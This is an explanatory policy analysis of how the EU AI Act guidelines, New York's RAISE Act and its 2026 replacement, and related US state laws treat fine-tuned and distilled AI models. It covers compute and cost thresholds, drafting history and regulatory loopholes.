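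The Commission accepts estimates of training compute with an error margin of 30 percent. Someone who downloads an open-weight model knows how many weights it has and needs only a reasonable guess at the number of training tokens, so the fallback should apply less often than developers' secrecy would imply. But the margin is wide. If the parent model's compute is estimated at 1.2 × 10^26 floating-point operations, the one-third threshold could be anywhere from 2.8 × 10^25 to 5.2 × 10^25.

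Orrick notes that the Commission doesn't say whether one company's successive modifications count together, and advises companies to keep a running total. Training split between companies can also fall outside the rule, as it could under SB 1047. If two companies in turn add 25 percent each, neither reaches the one-third threshold.

The two thresholds can also leave a model with no one responsible for its systemic risk. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations, using another 2 × 10^24. The total of 1.1 × 10^25 exceeds the systemic-risk line of 10^25, but the original model is below that line, and the modifier used only 22 percent of the original's training compute, less than the one-third threshold. The Commission would have to rely on the broader test of a significant change to make the modifier a provider.

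Below the one-third threshold, it is unclear who is responsible for a modified model. Orrick infers that the original provider is, unless the modifier sells the model under its own name. The Commission's reasoning gives this some support for systemic-risk models, because if only large modifications are unforeseeable, the original provider should presumably plan for smaller ones. But the Act doesn't require modifiers to tell the original provider what they changed. Orrick suggests that providers write reporting duties, audit rights and indemnities into their contracts. That could work with a paying licensee, but not with thousands of anonymous downloaders. Extra licence conditions might also make an ordinary open-weight model lose its exemption from the documentation duties, though the Commission does allow proportionate safety restrictions.

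### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The one-third rule appears not to have changed before that date. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a July summary of amendments to the Act, mentions no change to the rule, though it apparently misdates the guidelines to 2026.

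The Commission's first formal step was to request information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as the 29th. According to Mondaq, one set of requests concerned safety and security, and another went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. In October the Commission was still reviewing replies and had not named the companies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), which adds that a request doesn't establish a violation.

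As far as is publicly known, the Commission has not yet applied the one-third rule to anyone. One of the unnamed companies could be a modifier, since a modifier that passes the one-third threshold must publish a summary of the data it added.

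## The distillation clause in New York's RAISE Act as passed

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it, made a teacher model's size the reason for regulating its student, whereas the European Commission leaves the teacher's training out of the student's compute total. *NY State Has a New Frontier Model Bill*, a short LessWrong post published the day Assembly Member Alex Bores introduced the bill, called the distillation clause the biggest difference from earlier bills in the style of SB 1047. Both houses passed the bill on 12 June 2025, according to Open States' *S 6953*. Governor Hochul signed it that December, but the text that replaced it in March 2026 has no distillation clause.

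The clause applied to distilled models that cost more than $5 million to train. But the law's duties fell only on companies that had spent more than $100 million on frontier models, so a startup with $5 million to spend on distillation would not have had to comply with them, contrary to some critics' reading.

### The test for the model and the test for the company

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), print S6953-B, defines frontier models in section 1420. Paragraph (a) of the definition covers a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. Paragraph (b) covers a model "produced by applying knowledge distillation to a frontier model as defined in paragraph (a)" if the distilled model's compute cost exceeds $5 million. Paragraph (b) sets no minimum number of operations for the distilled model, so either a model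 with 5 billion weights or one with 500 billion could qualify.

The cost condition in paragraph (a) has no counterpart in SB 53, and it affects distilled models as well as their parents. At $2 per chip-hour, the trillion-weight parent from the earlier examples costs $167 million to train and qualifies, but at $1.20 it costs exactly $100 million and doesn't. A later parent trained with the same 1.2 × 10^26 operations at that price would be outside the law, as would every model distilled from it. A reader made the point about the parent in a comment on *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a June 2025 walk through the bill by the commentator thezvi, and predicted that the loophole would get easier to use as hardware got cheaper.

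The company test is the definition of "large developer", which covers anyone who has trained at least one frontier model and has spent more than $100 million in total on computation for training frontier models. Accredited universities are exempt to the extent that they are doing academic research. Anyone who trains a paragraph (a) model passes this test, since the computation for that model alone costs more than $100 million. The spending total therefore matters only for a company whose frontier models are all distilled from somebody else's.

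### What counted as knowledge distillation

People in the industry now use "distillation" loosely. In Senate testimony, the policy researcher Toner (2026) described it as any technique that uses a more advanced model's outputs to improve a less advanced one, but said it began as a way to make a smaller model with comparable knowledge and abilities. New York's definition follows the older sense. It requires a "supervised learning technique", a larger model that helps to train a smaller one, and "similar or equivalent capabilities", and each requirement excludes some cases.

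Supervised learning means training on examples that come with the right answer, which includes training a student on its teacher's answers. Reinforcement learning normally isn't supervised learning, because the student writes its own attempts and learns only how good each one was. A company could have a covered teacher score millions of the student's chemistry solutions, train the student on the scores, and argue with good reason that it had not applied knowledge distillation.

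The two methods can be very similar. A company could have the student write ten attempts at each problem, have the teacher pick the best one, and then train the student to imitate the chosen attempts. This is a supervised technique that uses a larger model, so it is probably within the definition, even though the teacher only judges the student's work, as in the reinforcement learning example. The definition would also have covered a company that trained first on the teacher's answers and later on its scores, because it doesn't require distillation to be the student's only training.

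The clause gives no unit for "larger" and "smaller." If the words refer to weights, the clause does not cover a student as large as its parent. For example, training a new trillion-weight model on a trillion tokens of the parent's output takes 6 × 10^24 operations and costs about $8.3 million. That is well above the cost floor, but the student is no smaller than the parent. If the words refer to training operations, the same student is a twentieth of the parent's size and the clause applies. The Act gives the operations reading some support because paragraph (a) measures models that way, but most engineers would probably go by the weights. Even the number of weights is ambiguous for a model that uses only some of them on each token.

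A developer is unlikely to make a model larger just to escape a safety law, since a larger model costs more to run for every customer. But a rival that wants to match the teacher model rather than make a cheaper version might build one of the same size anyway. If the rival distilled a closed model through its paid interface, it might not know which model was larger.

The Act doesn't specify how close "similar or equivalent capabilities" have to be, or on which tests. In the earlier invented example, the student scored only five points below its teacher on a hard chemistry test, so the two look similar on that test. But if the student is much worse at programming, law and French, a developer could argue that their capabilities as a whole are not similar. Bores supported this broader comparison in a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *The RAISE Act*, describing the clause as covering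 a smaller model whose performance is both similar to the original's and as broad.

On that reading, the Act doesn't cover a narrow student model. A company could spend $20 million distilling only the teacher's knowledge of chemistry into a small model, and the result wouldn't count as a frontier model, although chemical weapons are one of the dangers the Act names. This is close to the small, specialised model that Governor Newsom had in mind when he vetoed SB 1047. A prosecutor could argue that the relevant capabilities are the dangerous ones, which would fit the Act's purpose better, but the definition doesn't mention danger.

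The clause also leaves unclear whether the student must turn out similar to its teacher or whether the developer only has to be aiming for that. If results count, a company can't know whether the clause applies until it has trained and tested the student. This is less of a problem than it would have been under SB 1047, because most of New York's duties start before release rather than before training.

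Because the clause refers to paragraph (a), it does not cover a model distilled from another distilled model. Suppose a laboratory distils the parent into a model with 200 billion weights, then uses that model to teach one with 50 billion. The clause can cover the first student, whose teacher is a paragraph (a) model, but not the second, however much its training cost. The drafters may have wanted to stop the clause from covering a frontier model's descendants indefinitely. But stopping after one step gives developers an easy way around it. A developer can distil the parent into an intermediate model for less than $5 million, which is not a frontier model either, and use that to teach the final model. Training the second student partly on the parent's own answers would bring it back under the clause.

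The definition may cover too much, because it sets no minimum amount of teacher output and doesn't require that the developer meant to use any. The web now contains a lot of text written by large models, so a company that trains a $50 million model on web text is using "the output" of a larger model to some extent. A court would probably hold that a company "applies" distillation only if it does so on purpose. Deliberate distillation would be hard to prove, though, because the Act did not require developers to record what they trained a model on.

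### What the $5 million measured

The Act defines "compute cost" as the cost of the computation used in "the final training run of a model", priced at the average published rate for cloud computing in the United States when training starts. The person training the model makes the estimate. The definition excludes failed runs, experiments, salaries and the computation the teacher model used to generate the student's training data.

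At $2 per chip-hour, $5 million buys 3.6 × 10^24 operations, enough to train a 50-billion-weight student on 12 trillion tokens. The chemistry student from the earlier examples would have cost about $4.2 million, so it was not a frontier model. Including the teacher's computation on the solutions, about $280,000, would have raised the cost to $4.5 million, still below $5 million.

The exclusion matters more when most of the computation goes into generating the teacher's text. Suppose the teacher writes 15 trillion tokens, as in the example used for SB 53, and the company trains a 50-billion-weight student on the best 3.3 trillion. Writing the tokens costs $41.7 million and training on them costs about $1.4 million. Because only the training counts, the company is $3.6 million below a $5 million floor after spending $43 million on computation. The European Commission, by comparison, would count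 the computation for all the text if the text wasn't public. If the company bought the answers through the teacher's paid interface instead of running the teacher itself, that money couldn't be described as spending on a training run.

The phrase "final training run" is ambiguous. Developers generally use it for the run that produced the released model, including all its stages but not the earlier experiments. Read literally, it could mean only the last stage. For the chemistry student, that stage was the training on the teacher's solutions, which cost about $42,000. On the same reading, a developer could have left pre-training out of the cost of a $20 million student.

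A company that started from somebody else's small model didn't need that argument. It could download an open-weight model with 50 billion weights, train it on the teacher's chemistry solutions, and spend the same $42,000. The Act doesn't clearly say whether the original developer's costs count, but "the cost incurred" by "the person doing the training" suggests that each company counts only its own. Two equally capable students could then fall on opposite sides of the cost floor because one company paid for the pre-training itself.

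New York's clause applied regardless of where a model's weights came from, so it treated pruned models and students trained from random weights more alike than SB 53 does. The pruned model in the SB 53 example, retrained on the parent's answers with 5 × 10^24 operations, would have cost $6.9 million and counted as a frontier model. A student trained from random weights at the same cost would also have counted as one.

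The Act fixed the floor at $5 million and had no mechanism for changing it. At $1 per chip-hour, $5 million buys 24 trillion tokens of training for a 50-billion-weight student, compared with 12 trillion at $2. As computation got cheaper, developers could have trained better students while staying below the floor.

### How the drafters moved the $5 million

The distillation clause did not originally include the floor. Bores's Assembly version dates from 5 March 2025 and, according to Open States, was reprinted on 16 May and 9 June. Andrew Gounardes introduced the same bill in the Senate on 27 March. FastDemocracy dates its print A to 3 June, and print B followed on 9 June, three days before the final votes. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) reproduces the Assembly's print B, whose definitions match the Senate's.

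The table compares the text as passed with the New York State Senate's introduced print and print A. The two prints are the same on every point in the table.

| Subject | Introduced print and print A | Print B, as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled model | A frontier model at any cost | A frontier model if it cost more than $5 million |
| Compute cost | Computation used in "training a model" | Computation used in the final training run |
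| Large developer | Has trained one frontier model costing over $5 million and spent over $100 million on frontier models in total | Has trained one frontier model and spent over $100 million on frontier models in total |
| Company planning to become a large developer | Had to write a short safety protocol before training | No duties |
| Yearly outside audit, whistleblower protection | Included | Not included |

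The earlier text applied the $5 million threshold to the company. A laboratory that had already trained a flagship model met it, so every student it distilled from that model counted as a frontier model, even one that cost $50,000. Moving the threshold into the distillation clause exempted the laboratory's students that cost less than $5 million. The change didn't affect companies that had trained only such students, because they weren't large developers under either text.

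The move also changed the spending total. Under the early prints, a company with one $6 million student model and twenty $4.9 million ones had spent $104 million on frontier models and was a large developer. Under print B, only the $6 million model counted, so the company was $94 million short of the threshold.

A commenter on *RTFB the RAISE Act* thought the new floor was important for a different kind of company, such as a hedge fund that had spent $100 million on specialised models, at least one of them costing $5 million, and then had an intern distil a very large open-weight model for a few hundred dollars. The earlier text would not have covered that fund either. Its specialised models were not frontier models unless they met paragraph (a) or had been distilled from one that did, so the $100 million didn't count, and the intern's few hundred dollars was far too little to bring the fund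 under the Act.

The bill does not explain the change, but it brought the text into line with what its sponsor had been telling people. In the podcast, which predates the June amendments, Bores said that a distilled model counted only if the developer had spent at least $5 million on it. The version then before the legislature did not contain that condition.

Narrowing "training" to "the final training run" had a similar effect. Under the earlier wording, a regulator could have argued that the teacher's 15 trillion tokens were computation "used in training" the student, which would have raised the student's counted cost from $1.4 million to $43 million. The earlier wording might also have included abandoned runs and experiments, which are hard to allocate to one model. The amendment made the cost easier to calculate, but the figure now leaves out most of what some students cost.

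Print A had already removed the state's only regular source of information about costs. The introduced print capped fines at 5 percent of what a developer had spent on computation for its frontier models, or 15 percent for later violations, and required the developer to report that spending to the Attorney General every year. Print A replaced the percentages with fixed sums and dropped the report. Under the law as passed, a developer decided for itself whether a student had cost more than $5 million and didn't have to tell anyone.

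### Who had to comply

The cases below assume that every student meets the definition of distillation and that its teacher is a paragraph (a) model.

| Company | Distilled models that are frontier models | Total spent on frontier models | Duties for its distilled models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with a $167 million flagship and an $8 million student | One | $175 million | Yes |
| The same laboratory with a $3 million student | None | $167 million | No |
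| Startup with one student at $6 million | One | $6 million | No |
| Firm with nineteen students at $5.1 million each | Nineteen | $96.9 million | No |
| Firm with twenty students at $5.1 million each | Twenty | $102 million | Yes, for all twenty |
| Firm with forty students at $4.9 million each | None | $0 | No |
| Rival with one student at $110 million | One | $110 million | Yes |

For a student model with 50 billion weights, $8 million pays for about 19 trillion tokens of training and $3 million for about 7 trillion. The Act covered only the laboratory's $8 million student, though the two might differ by a few points on a benchmark. Both could carry the flagship's name with "mini" added, and both may have acquired the same knowledge of chemistry from the flagship.

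The startup's model counted as a frontier model, but no duties applied to it because the Act gave them to "the large developer of such frontier model", and this model had no large developer. The company that trained the teacher model didn't fill that role because it had not trained the student.

Bores described the route in the fifth row, saying that a company could become a large developer by training one model for $100 million, by doing twenty distillations at $5 million each, or by any combination of the two. A firm seems unlikely to do twenty such distillations except over many years, and one that wanted to avoid the law could keep each student model at $4.9 million and never qualify.

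A single expensive student model is more plausible. At $2 per chip-hour, $110 million buys 7.9 × 10^25 operations, which is below the 10^26 threshold. A well-funded rival that trained such a model largely on a covered teacher's output is the best example of a company that the distillation clause would have brought under the law when paragraph (a) did not.

Only spending on frontier models counted towards making a company a large developer. Suppose a technology firm spends $250 million training two models of its own, with 9 × 10^25 operations each, and then $6 million distilling a competitor's flagship. Only the $6 million went on frontier models, so the firm has no duties, although it has the money and the engineers to run a serious safety programme.

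The clause therefore applied mainly to laboratories that already had a flagship model above the threshold, and its main effect was to extend their duties to their own smaller models. Toner told the Senate that major AI companies routinely distil their most advanced models, and gave Google's Gemini Flash series as an example. In June 2025 thezvi asked o3-pro, an OpenAI model, how many distilled models had cost more than $5 million. It answered that there were probably none, with Anthropic's small Claude Haiku as a possible exception. It predicted that by 2029 about six American companies would be training frontier models, and about six more, starting with Cohere, would be spending over $5 million on distilling a model. These are a chatbot's guesses and deserve little weight. Even if they were right, each of the six distillers would have needed to spend roughly another $95 million on frontier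 models before the law applied to it.

### DeepSeek, the case the sponsor had in mind

Bores said the clause was "largely in response to DeepSeek", a Chinese company whose cheap and capable models had surprised the industry a few months earlier. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, put the reported training cost of DeepSeek's V3 model at about $6 million and repeated the claim that the company had trained on OpenAI's outputs. When Labenz asked what would be lost if the legislature deleted the clause, Bores answered that the law would not cover anything like DeepSeek.

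He conceded that the law would not have covered V3, because he took its teacher to be OpenAI's o1, which he thought was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. But he expected the law to apply to a future version distilled from a covered model, as long as people in New York could use it.

That is doubtful under his own bill. A company whose only frontier model is a $6 million distilled model has spent far less than the $100 million threshold and is not a large developer. Bores stressed that threshold several times in the same conversation as a protection for small companies, and it protects DeepSeek in the same way. The clause would have reached a foreign rival only if the rival had built a long series of distilled models, one costing over $100 million, or a flagship of its own. In the last case, paragraph (a) would already have made the rival a large developer.

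The Act was also hard to enforce against some foreign developers. Eden points out in *New York's RAISE Act*, a client note for the law firm BurgherGray, that the state's Attorney General has no practical way to get records or collect a fine from a Chinese developer with no presence in the United States. The Act applied to any model "developed, deployed, or operating" even partly in New York, but nobody else in the chain had a duty that the state could have enforced instead. A cloud company that hosted the foreign model, for example, had no such duty because it wasn't the developer.

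### The objection that the clause trapped startups

Eden calls the clause "the knowledge distillation trap". In his example, a startup with $30 million in capital spends $5 million training a model by distillation. It then has to write safety protocols about mass casualties and billion-dollar damage, review them every year and keep the records for five years. He thinks this could deter innovation where experimentation is most valuable.

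The startup would have had none of these duties. It has spent $5 million on frontier models, and with $30 million in capital it can't have spent $100 million. Eden doesn't mention the $100 million test. He defines a large developer by annual revenue above $500 million, a test agreed for the replacement law and absent from the signed text, and combines it with the distillation clause. His startup is safe on that test too, since he says himself that it is nowhere near $500 million. It could only be caught if the duties applied to everyone who trained a frontier model, and under both versions of "large developer" they don't. (A distillation clause in a law like SB 53, which has some duties for frontier developers of any revenue, really would reach startups.)

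Part of the confusion comes from summaries that leave out the company test. Fisher Phillips' *New York Poised to Enact First of Its Kind AI Safety Law* gives the threshold as a compute cost of over $100 million, "or $5M+ for certain 'distilled' versions", as if meeting either figure were enough for the law to apply. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* and Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) give both tests correctly.

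Chamber of Progress, which had also opposed SB 1047, called the bill an eviction notice for New York's 9,000 AI startups. thezvi replied that "exactly zero" of them would have to do anything. He was nearly right, but the Act contained one way for a small company to become a large developer, which neither side seems to have mentioned. If a developer transferred all its intellectual property rights in a frontier model and kept none, the buyer "shall be considered the large developer", and the text sets no minimum spending for the buyer. A startup that bought an $8 million distilled model outright from a laboratory would have taken on a large developer's duties, though few startups buy models that way.

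The AI Alliance, an association of open-source developers, researchers and non-profit groups, made a more careful argument. In a letter to the legislature's leaders, it warned that startups would lose access to open-source models in two ways (AI Alliance, 2025). Large developers might stop releasing the models because of the regulatory risk, and companies that build AI "derived from frontier models" might face obligations. The second worry fails for the same reason as Eden's. The first doesn't depend on startups having duties, and opponents of SB 1047 had raised the same fear that Meta would stop publishing weights.

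AI Alliance's campaign page, *RAISE Act campaign*, applied this to distillation. It said a covered open-source developer would have to assess and mitigate all the potential risks of any smaller model distilled from its own, which it called impossible. The bill did require the developer's safety protocol to describe how it tests whether its model could "be used to create another frontier model" in a way that raises the risk of critical harm. The similar phrase in SB 1047, "another covered model", left out small student models. New York's distillation clause made student models that cost more than $5 million frontier models, so the developer of an open-weight teacher would have had to consider them.

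But the association exaggerated the duty. The protocol had to describe a procedure for testing the teacher, and the developer didn't have to examine each student that strangers made from it. Students that cost less than $5 million weren't frontier models, so this passage didn't apply to them. A developer might still have had to consider them under its general duty to take appropriate safeguards, if it could foresee that people would use them to cause a catastrophe. Estimating what a teacher can pass on is difficult, but a developer can try by distilling a student or two before release.

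### What a covered student's developer had to do

For a student above the floor, a large developer had the same duties as for its flagship. Before deploying the model, it had to:

- put a written safety and security protocol into practice, including tests for the risk of critical harm;
- publish the protocol with redactions and send it to the Attorney General and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services;
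- record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and keep the records until five years after the model is withdrawn;
- implement appropriate safeguards against an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

The developer could not deploy the student if doing so would create such a risk. It had to review the protocol every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours of learning of them. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and only the Attorney General could sue. "Critical harm" meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused by a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or by a model committing a serious crime without meaningful human intervention.

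By then the bill no longer included the yearly audit or the protections for employees who report dangers. In the podcast, Bores listed both among the bill's main provisions, and descriptions based on the spring versions still include them.

Deploying a frontier model meant using it or making it available to others, with exceptions for training, developing and evaluating it. The definition began with "to use", so it also covered internal use, although thezvi read it as covering external release only. A laboratory that ran an $8 million student model internally, for example to write code for its other products, would probably have needed a protocol for it.

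Neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 as enacted places requirements like these on a student trained from random weights with fewer than 10^26 operations. How much they would have added in practice is less certain. A laboratory with a flagship already needed a protocol, and it could probably have extended it to the student with a few more tests. The Act let the developer choose the tests and didn't require them to be as thorough as the flagship's. Its ban on unreasonably risky deployment was more demanding because the student had to meet it separately from the flagship. If the flagship was safe only because of monitoring on the company's servers, the laboratory couldn't assume that a student with downloadable weights was also safe.

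### Fine-tuned models had no clause of their own

The Act as passed doesn't mention fine-tuning. It has no category like SB 1047's derivatives, nor SB 53's wording that adds later training to the original run. A startup that fine-tuned an open-weight model for $14,000 would have had no duties under the Act, even if the resulting model was a frontier model, because the startup would have been far below the threshold of $100 million in spending on frontier models.

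The distillation clause covers only models smaller than the one they came from, which would have mattered to a laboratory that was already a large developer. Suppose the laboratory spends $8 million fine-tuning a rival's open-weight flagship. The clause doesn't apply, because the fine-tuned model is no smaller than the original. Paragraph (a) covers it only if the rival's operations and costs count as the new model's own. The Act doesn't specify that they do, and its definition of compute cost suggests they don't if the $8 million run is the final training run. The same laboratory would have had to comply fully for an $8 million student distilled from that flagship, although the fine-tuned copy will often be more capable than the smaller student.

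The law addressed fine-tuning by outside parties through duties on the original developer, as SB 1047 had. Making a model available for "modification" or "copying" counted as deployment, so a developer had to have its protocol and safeguards in place before publishing the model's weights. The protocol had to describe how the developer tests whether people could modify the model in a way that raises the risk of critical harm. The developer also had to report any failure of the controls that limit modification if the failure gave demonstrable evidence of increased risk.

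Print B reduced the original developer's responsibility for harm caused by other people. The earlier prints counted such harm against the developer if its activities had made it "substantially easier or more likely". The final text did so only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence, and a different design, better security or better safety protocols could reasonably have prevented it. Courts have long decided negligence cases on foreseeability, although the AI Alliance called such concepts untested. A developer of open weights could have disputed that a harm was "probable", because it is much harder to show that a catastrophe will probably follow than to foresee that someone will remove a model's refusals.

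Reporting was harder still because developers often know little about versions that others make. According to Eden, Hochul's signing memo addressed this by noting that developers "may describe limitations on their knowledge" of incidents involving models that third parties have modified.

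## Why New York dropped the distillation clause, and what other states wrote instead

New York dropped its distillation clause when the legislature replaced the whole RAISE Act with a text based on California's SB 53. Nobody involved seems to have explained publicly why they dropped that clause in particular. The change was easy to miss because the law kept its name, its place in the statute book and its threshold of 10^26 operations.

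### From passage to replacement

The legislature passed the bill in June 2025, but it did not reach Governor Hochul until 9 December, according to Open States. New York governors often bargain over a chapter amendment at this stage. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains that the governor signs the bill as passed, and legislative leaders introduce a second bill with the changes the governor wants. Hochul had reportedly threatened to veto the bill if she could not replace its entire text with California's law.

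Hochul opened the negotiations with a proposal that copied SB 53 almost word for word, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). After an apparent stalemate, the sponsors, Andrew Gounardes and Alex Bores, won back several points. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must describe "in detail" how they handle risks. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services oversees the law.

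The sponsors lost the ban on releasing unsafe models and the test that selected companies by their spending on computing. City & State does not list distilled models among the wins or the losses.

Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December. Legislators introduced its replacement as A9449 in the Assembly on 6 January 2026 and as S8828 in the Senate two days later. According to BillSponsor, the Senate passed S8828 on 28 January, the Assembly passed it on 11 March, and Hochul received it on 20 March and signed it a week later.

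S8828 (New York State Senate, 2026) repeals the entire article and adds a new one with the same number. Cooley says the new definition of a frontier model is taken "nearly verbatim" from California's. New York therefore adopted California's cumulative count and the questions it leaves open, such as whether a company that fine-tunes someone else's model must count the original developer's operations.

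### Whether the clause was ever in force

On the most natural reading of the two acts, the clause was in force for eight days, from 19 to 26 March 2026.

The original act was to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law. Counting from 19 December, that was 19 March, the date the law firm Alston & Bird gave its clients. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, also expected the act to be enforceable 90 days after signing.

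S8828 moves the original act's starting date to 1 January 2027. That change took effect when Hochul signed the bill on 27 March, and the text does not backdate it. The repeal of the old article takes effect on the same day as the original act. The old article is therefore due to start and end at the same moment on 1 January 2027, so the distillation clause cannot return.

Courts would probably give effect to the postponement even though the act had already started, because they usually avoid a reading that makes a provision pointless. If the new date had no effect, the old article would have stayed in force since March and would lapse only when the repeal takes effect in January. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* also says that the amendment delays enforcement until January 2027.

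Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* records that the act entered into force on 19 March "with grace period". This only weakly supports the eight-day reading, because the entry lists the duties in S8828, which Hochul had not yet signed.

The eight days probably changed nothing in practice. A large developer that released an $8 million distilled model on 20 March would have needed a safety protocol for it, and one that learned of a safety incident that week would have had to report it within 72 hours. The Attorney General could in theory still argue that a developer broke the law by failing to do so. But both houses had already voted to replace the law by then, and a court would have little sympathy for a penalty based on the old text.

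### Reasons on record, and reasons people might infer

Hochul's approval memorandum contains the only official reason for dropping the clause. She objected that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) has the longest published extract, which goes on to list what she had agreed with the legislature: published frameworks with standardised criteria, incident reports within 72 hours and a new office to receive them. The extract does not mention distillation.

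NetChoice and the American Innovators Network, two technology lobby groups, opposed the bill in the legislature. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025) reports that by November tech groups were pressing Hochul to reject it. Berman and Oberfield say such lobbying persuaded her to temper the legislature's approach. MultiState and Cooley both report that the distillation clause was dropped, but neither gives a reason.

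The rest is inference. The best-supported explanation is that the clause disappeared because California's law, SB 53, had nothing like it. Once Hochul had proposed using SB 53, the sponsors had to argue for every addition to it. Bores had called the clause largely a response to the Chinese company DeepSeek, so he had a reason to ask for it back. He may have asked and failed, or cared more about the incident deadline and the new office.

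Another possible reason is that the clause fitted badly into the new law. California's structure gives some duties to every frontier developer, so a copied clause could have brought in startups, as critics had wrongly claimed the original did. But a few extra words limiting the clause to large frontier developers would have solved this, so it can't be the whole explanation.

Hochul's complaint about specificity concerned obligations on "large-scale models", and the remedy she described was a standard set of criteria for safety frameworks. The complaint could also apply to the clause's vague definition of distillation, but it would be a stretch to read it as a judgment on distillation.

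Federal politics may have played a part. On 11 December, eight days before Hochul signed, President Trump issued an executive order against a patchwork of state AI laws. Copying California removed one difference between the two largest state regimes, but Hochul accepted others, including a shorter reporting deadline and a fee that large developers pay towards the regulator's costs. Berman and Oberfield saw her signature as defiance of the president.

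### One distilled model, before and after

The laboratory with the trillion-weight flagship from the earlier examples might distil a sibling with 200 billion weights. Training the sibling from random weights on about 8 trillion tokens, many of them generated by the flagship, takes roughly 10^25 operations and costs about $13.9 million at $2 per chip-hour. The table assumes that the laboratory has revenue above $500 million and that the student models meet the old definition of distillation.

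| Model | RAISE Act as passed | Amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Flagship, 1.2 × 10^26 operations, $167 million | Frontier model | Frontier model |
| Distilled sibling from random weights, 10^25 operations, $13.9 million | Frontier model | Not a frontier model |
| Sibling pruned from the flagship and retrained on its answers, also with 10^25 operations | Frontier model | Frontier model, because its total is 1.3 × 10^26 |
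| Rival company's student, 7.9 × 10^25 operations, $110 million | Frontier model | Not a frontier model |

Under the old text, the laboratory would have had the same duties for the distilled model as for its flagship. Under the amended text, it may release the distilled model without testing it or publishing anything about it, and it does not have to report a serious incident that involves only that model.

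The rival in the last row had the most to gain from dropping the distillation clause. It has trained nothing above 10^26 operations, so only that clause would have brought it under the law. MultiState concludes that both versions cover the most advanced developers. That is broadly right about companies, but the conclusion leaves out rivals like this one and most of the smaller models that a covered laboratory sells.

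Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reported that the negotiated law has incident reporting requirements for "both big and small models". The law has requirements for big and small *developers*, but it covers a small model only if the model's cumulative compute exceeds 10^26 operations.

The amendment also removed duties on the developer of the teacher model. The old safety protocol had to address modification of the model by others and its use to create another frontier model. The new list of topics for a framework includes neither. A developer must still assess whether its flagship model has dangerous capabilities, but it doesn't have to consider the implications of those capabilities in a student model that someone else trains.

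A less visible change concerns harm caused by a student model. The old definition of critical harm covered crimes by any "artificial intelligence model", frontier or not, as long as a large developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model had caused or materially enabled them. Suppose a stranger distils a $1 million student from an open-weight flagship and the student, acting alone, carries out a cyberattack that does $2 billion in damage. Under the old text, the state could have argued that releasing the flagship enabled a critical harm, but it would also have had to show that the stranger's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence. The new definition of catastrophic risk requires an incident "involving a frontier model" in which that model does the damage itself. The attack falls outside this definition because the student is not a frontier model.

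S8828 also reduces the Attorney General's powers. The old text allowed her to ask a court for an injunction as well as penalties. The new section on violations provides only for penalties and cuts the maximums by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

S8828 omits the sentence in Hochul's memorandum about incidents involving models that third parties have modified. The omission probably matters little. A report needs to include only the date, a short description of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and whether it involved internal use, and a developer can add that it never saw the modified version.

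### What the financial regulator could restore by rule

New York's Department of Financial Services has wider rulemaking power than anything in California, where the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the definitions. New York's new office may adopt rules to implement the law and may consider further reporting or publication requirements that promote safety and transparency. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the department's rulemaking and enforcement authority as broad, but the enforcement power is narrower. The office can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file its disclosure statement or for filing false information, while the Attorney General brings lawsuits over frameworks and incident reports.

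The section on rules does not mention the definitions. A rule that classified distilled models as frontier models would contradict the statute's test of 10^26 operations, and a court would very probably strike it down.

A disclosure rule has better prospects. The office could require large frontier developers to disclose whether they use a frontier model to train smaller ones and how they considered the risks, since that information is about the frontier model, which the law covers. Requiring test results for each distilled model would be riskier, because the article applies "only" to frontier models. The office could argue that a distilled model's abilities are evidence of what the frontier model can pass on, but the statute's wording would give a laboratory a strong reply.

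The office could also settle questions that California has left open. A rule could state that anyone who modifies a model counts only their own operations, or that the computation a teacher model uses to generate training data counts towards the student model's total. Either rule would interpret the existing definition instead of replacing it.

From 1 January 2028, the office must also publish a yearly report that includes any changes to the law it recommends. It could use that report to ask the legislature for a new distillation clause. The proposed "RAISE Act 2.0" would bring back a test based on spending, but the test would reportedly determine which companies the law covers, not which models.

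### Illinois and Congress

Illinois's SB 315 follows the same template, with definitions close to those in SB 53, and adds a yearly outside audit. An auditor might well notice that a laboratory's smaller models share the flagship's dangerous knowledge, but the smaller model trained with 10^25 operations would presumably not be a frontier model in Illinois either.

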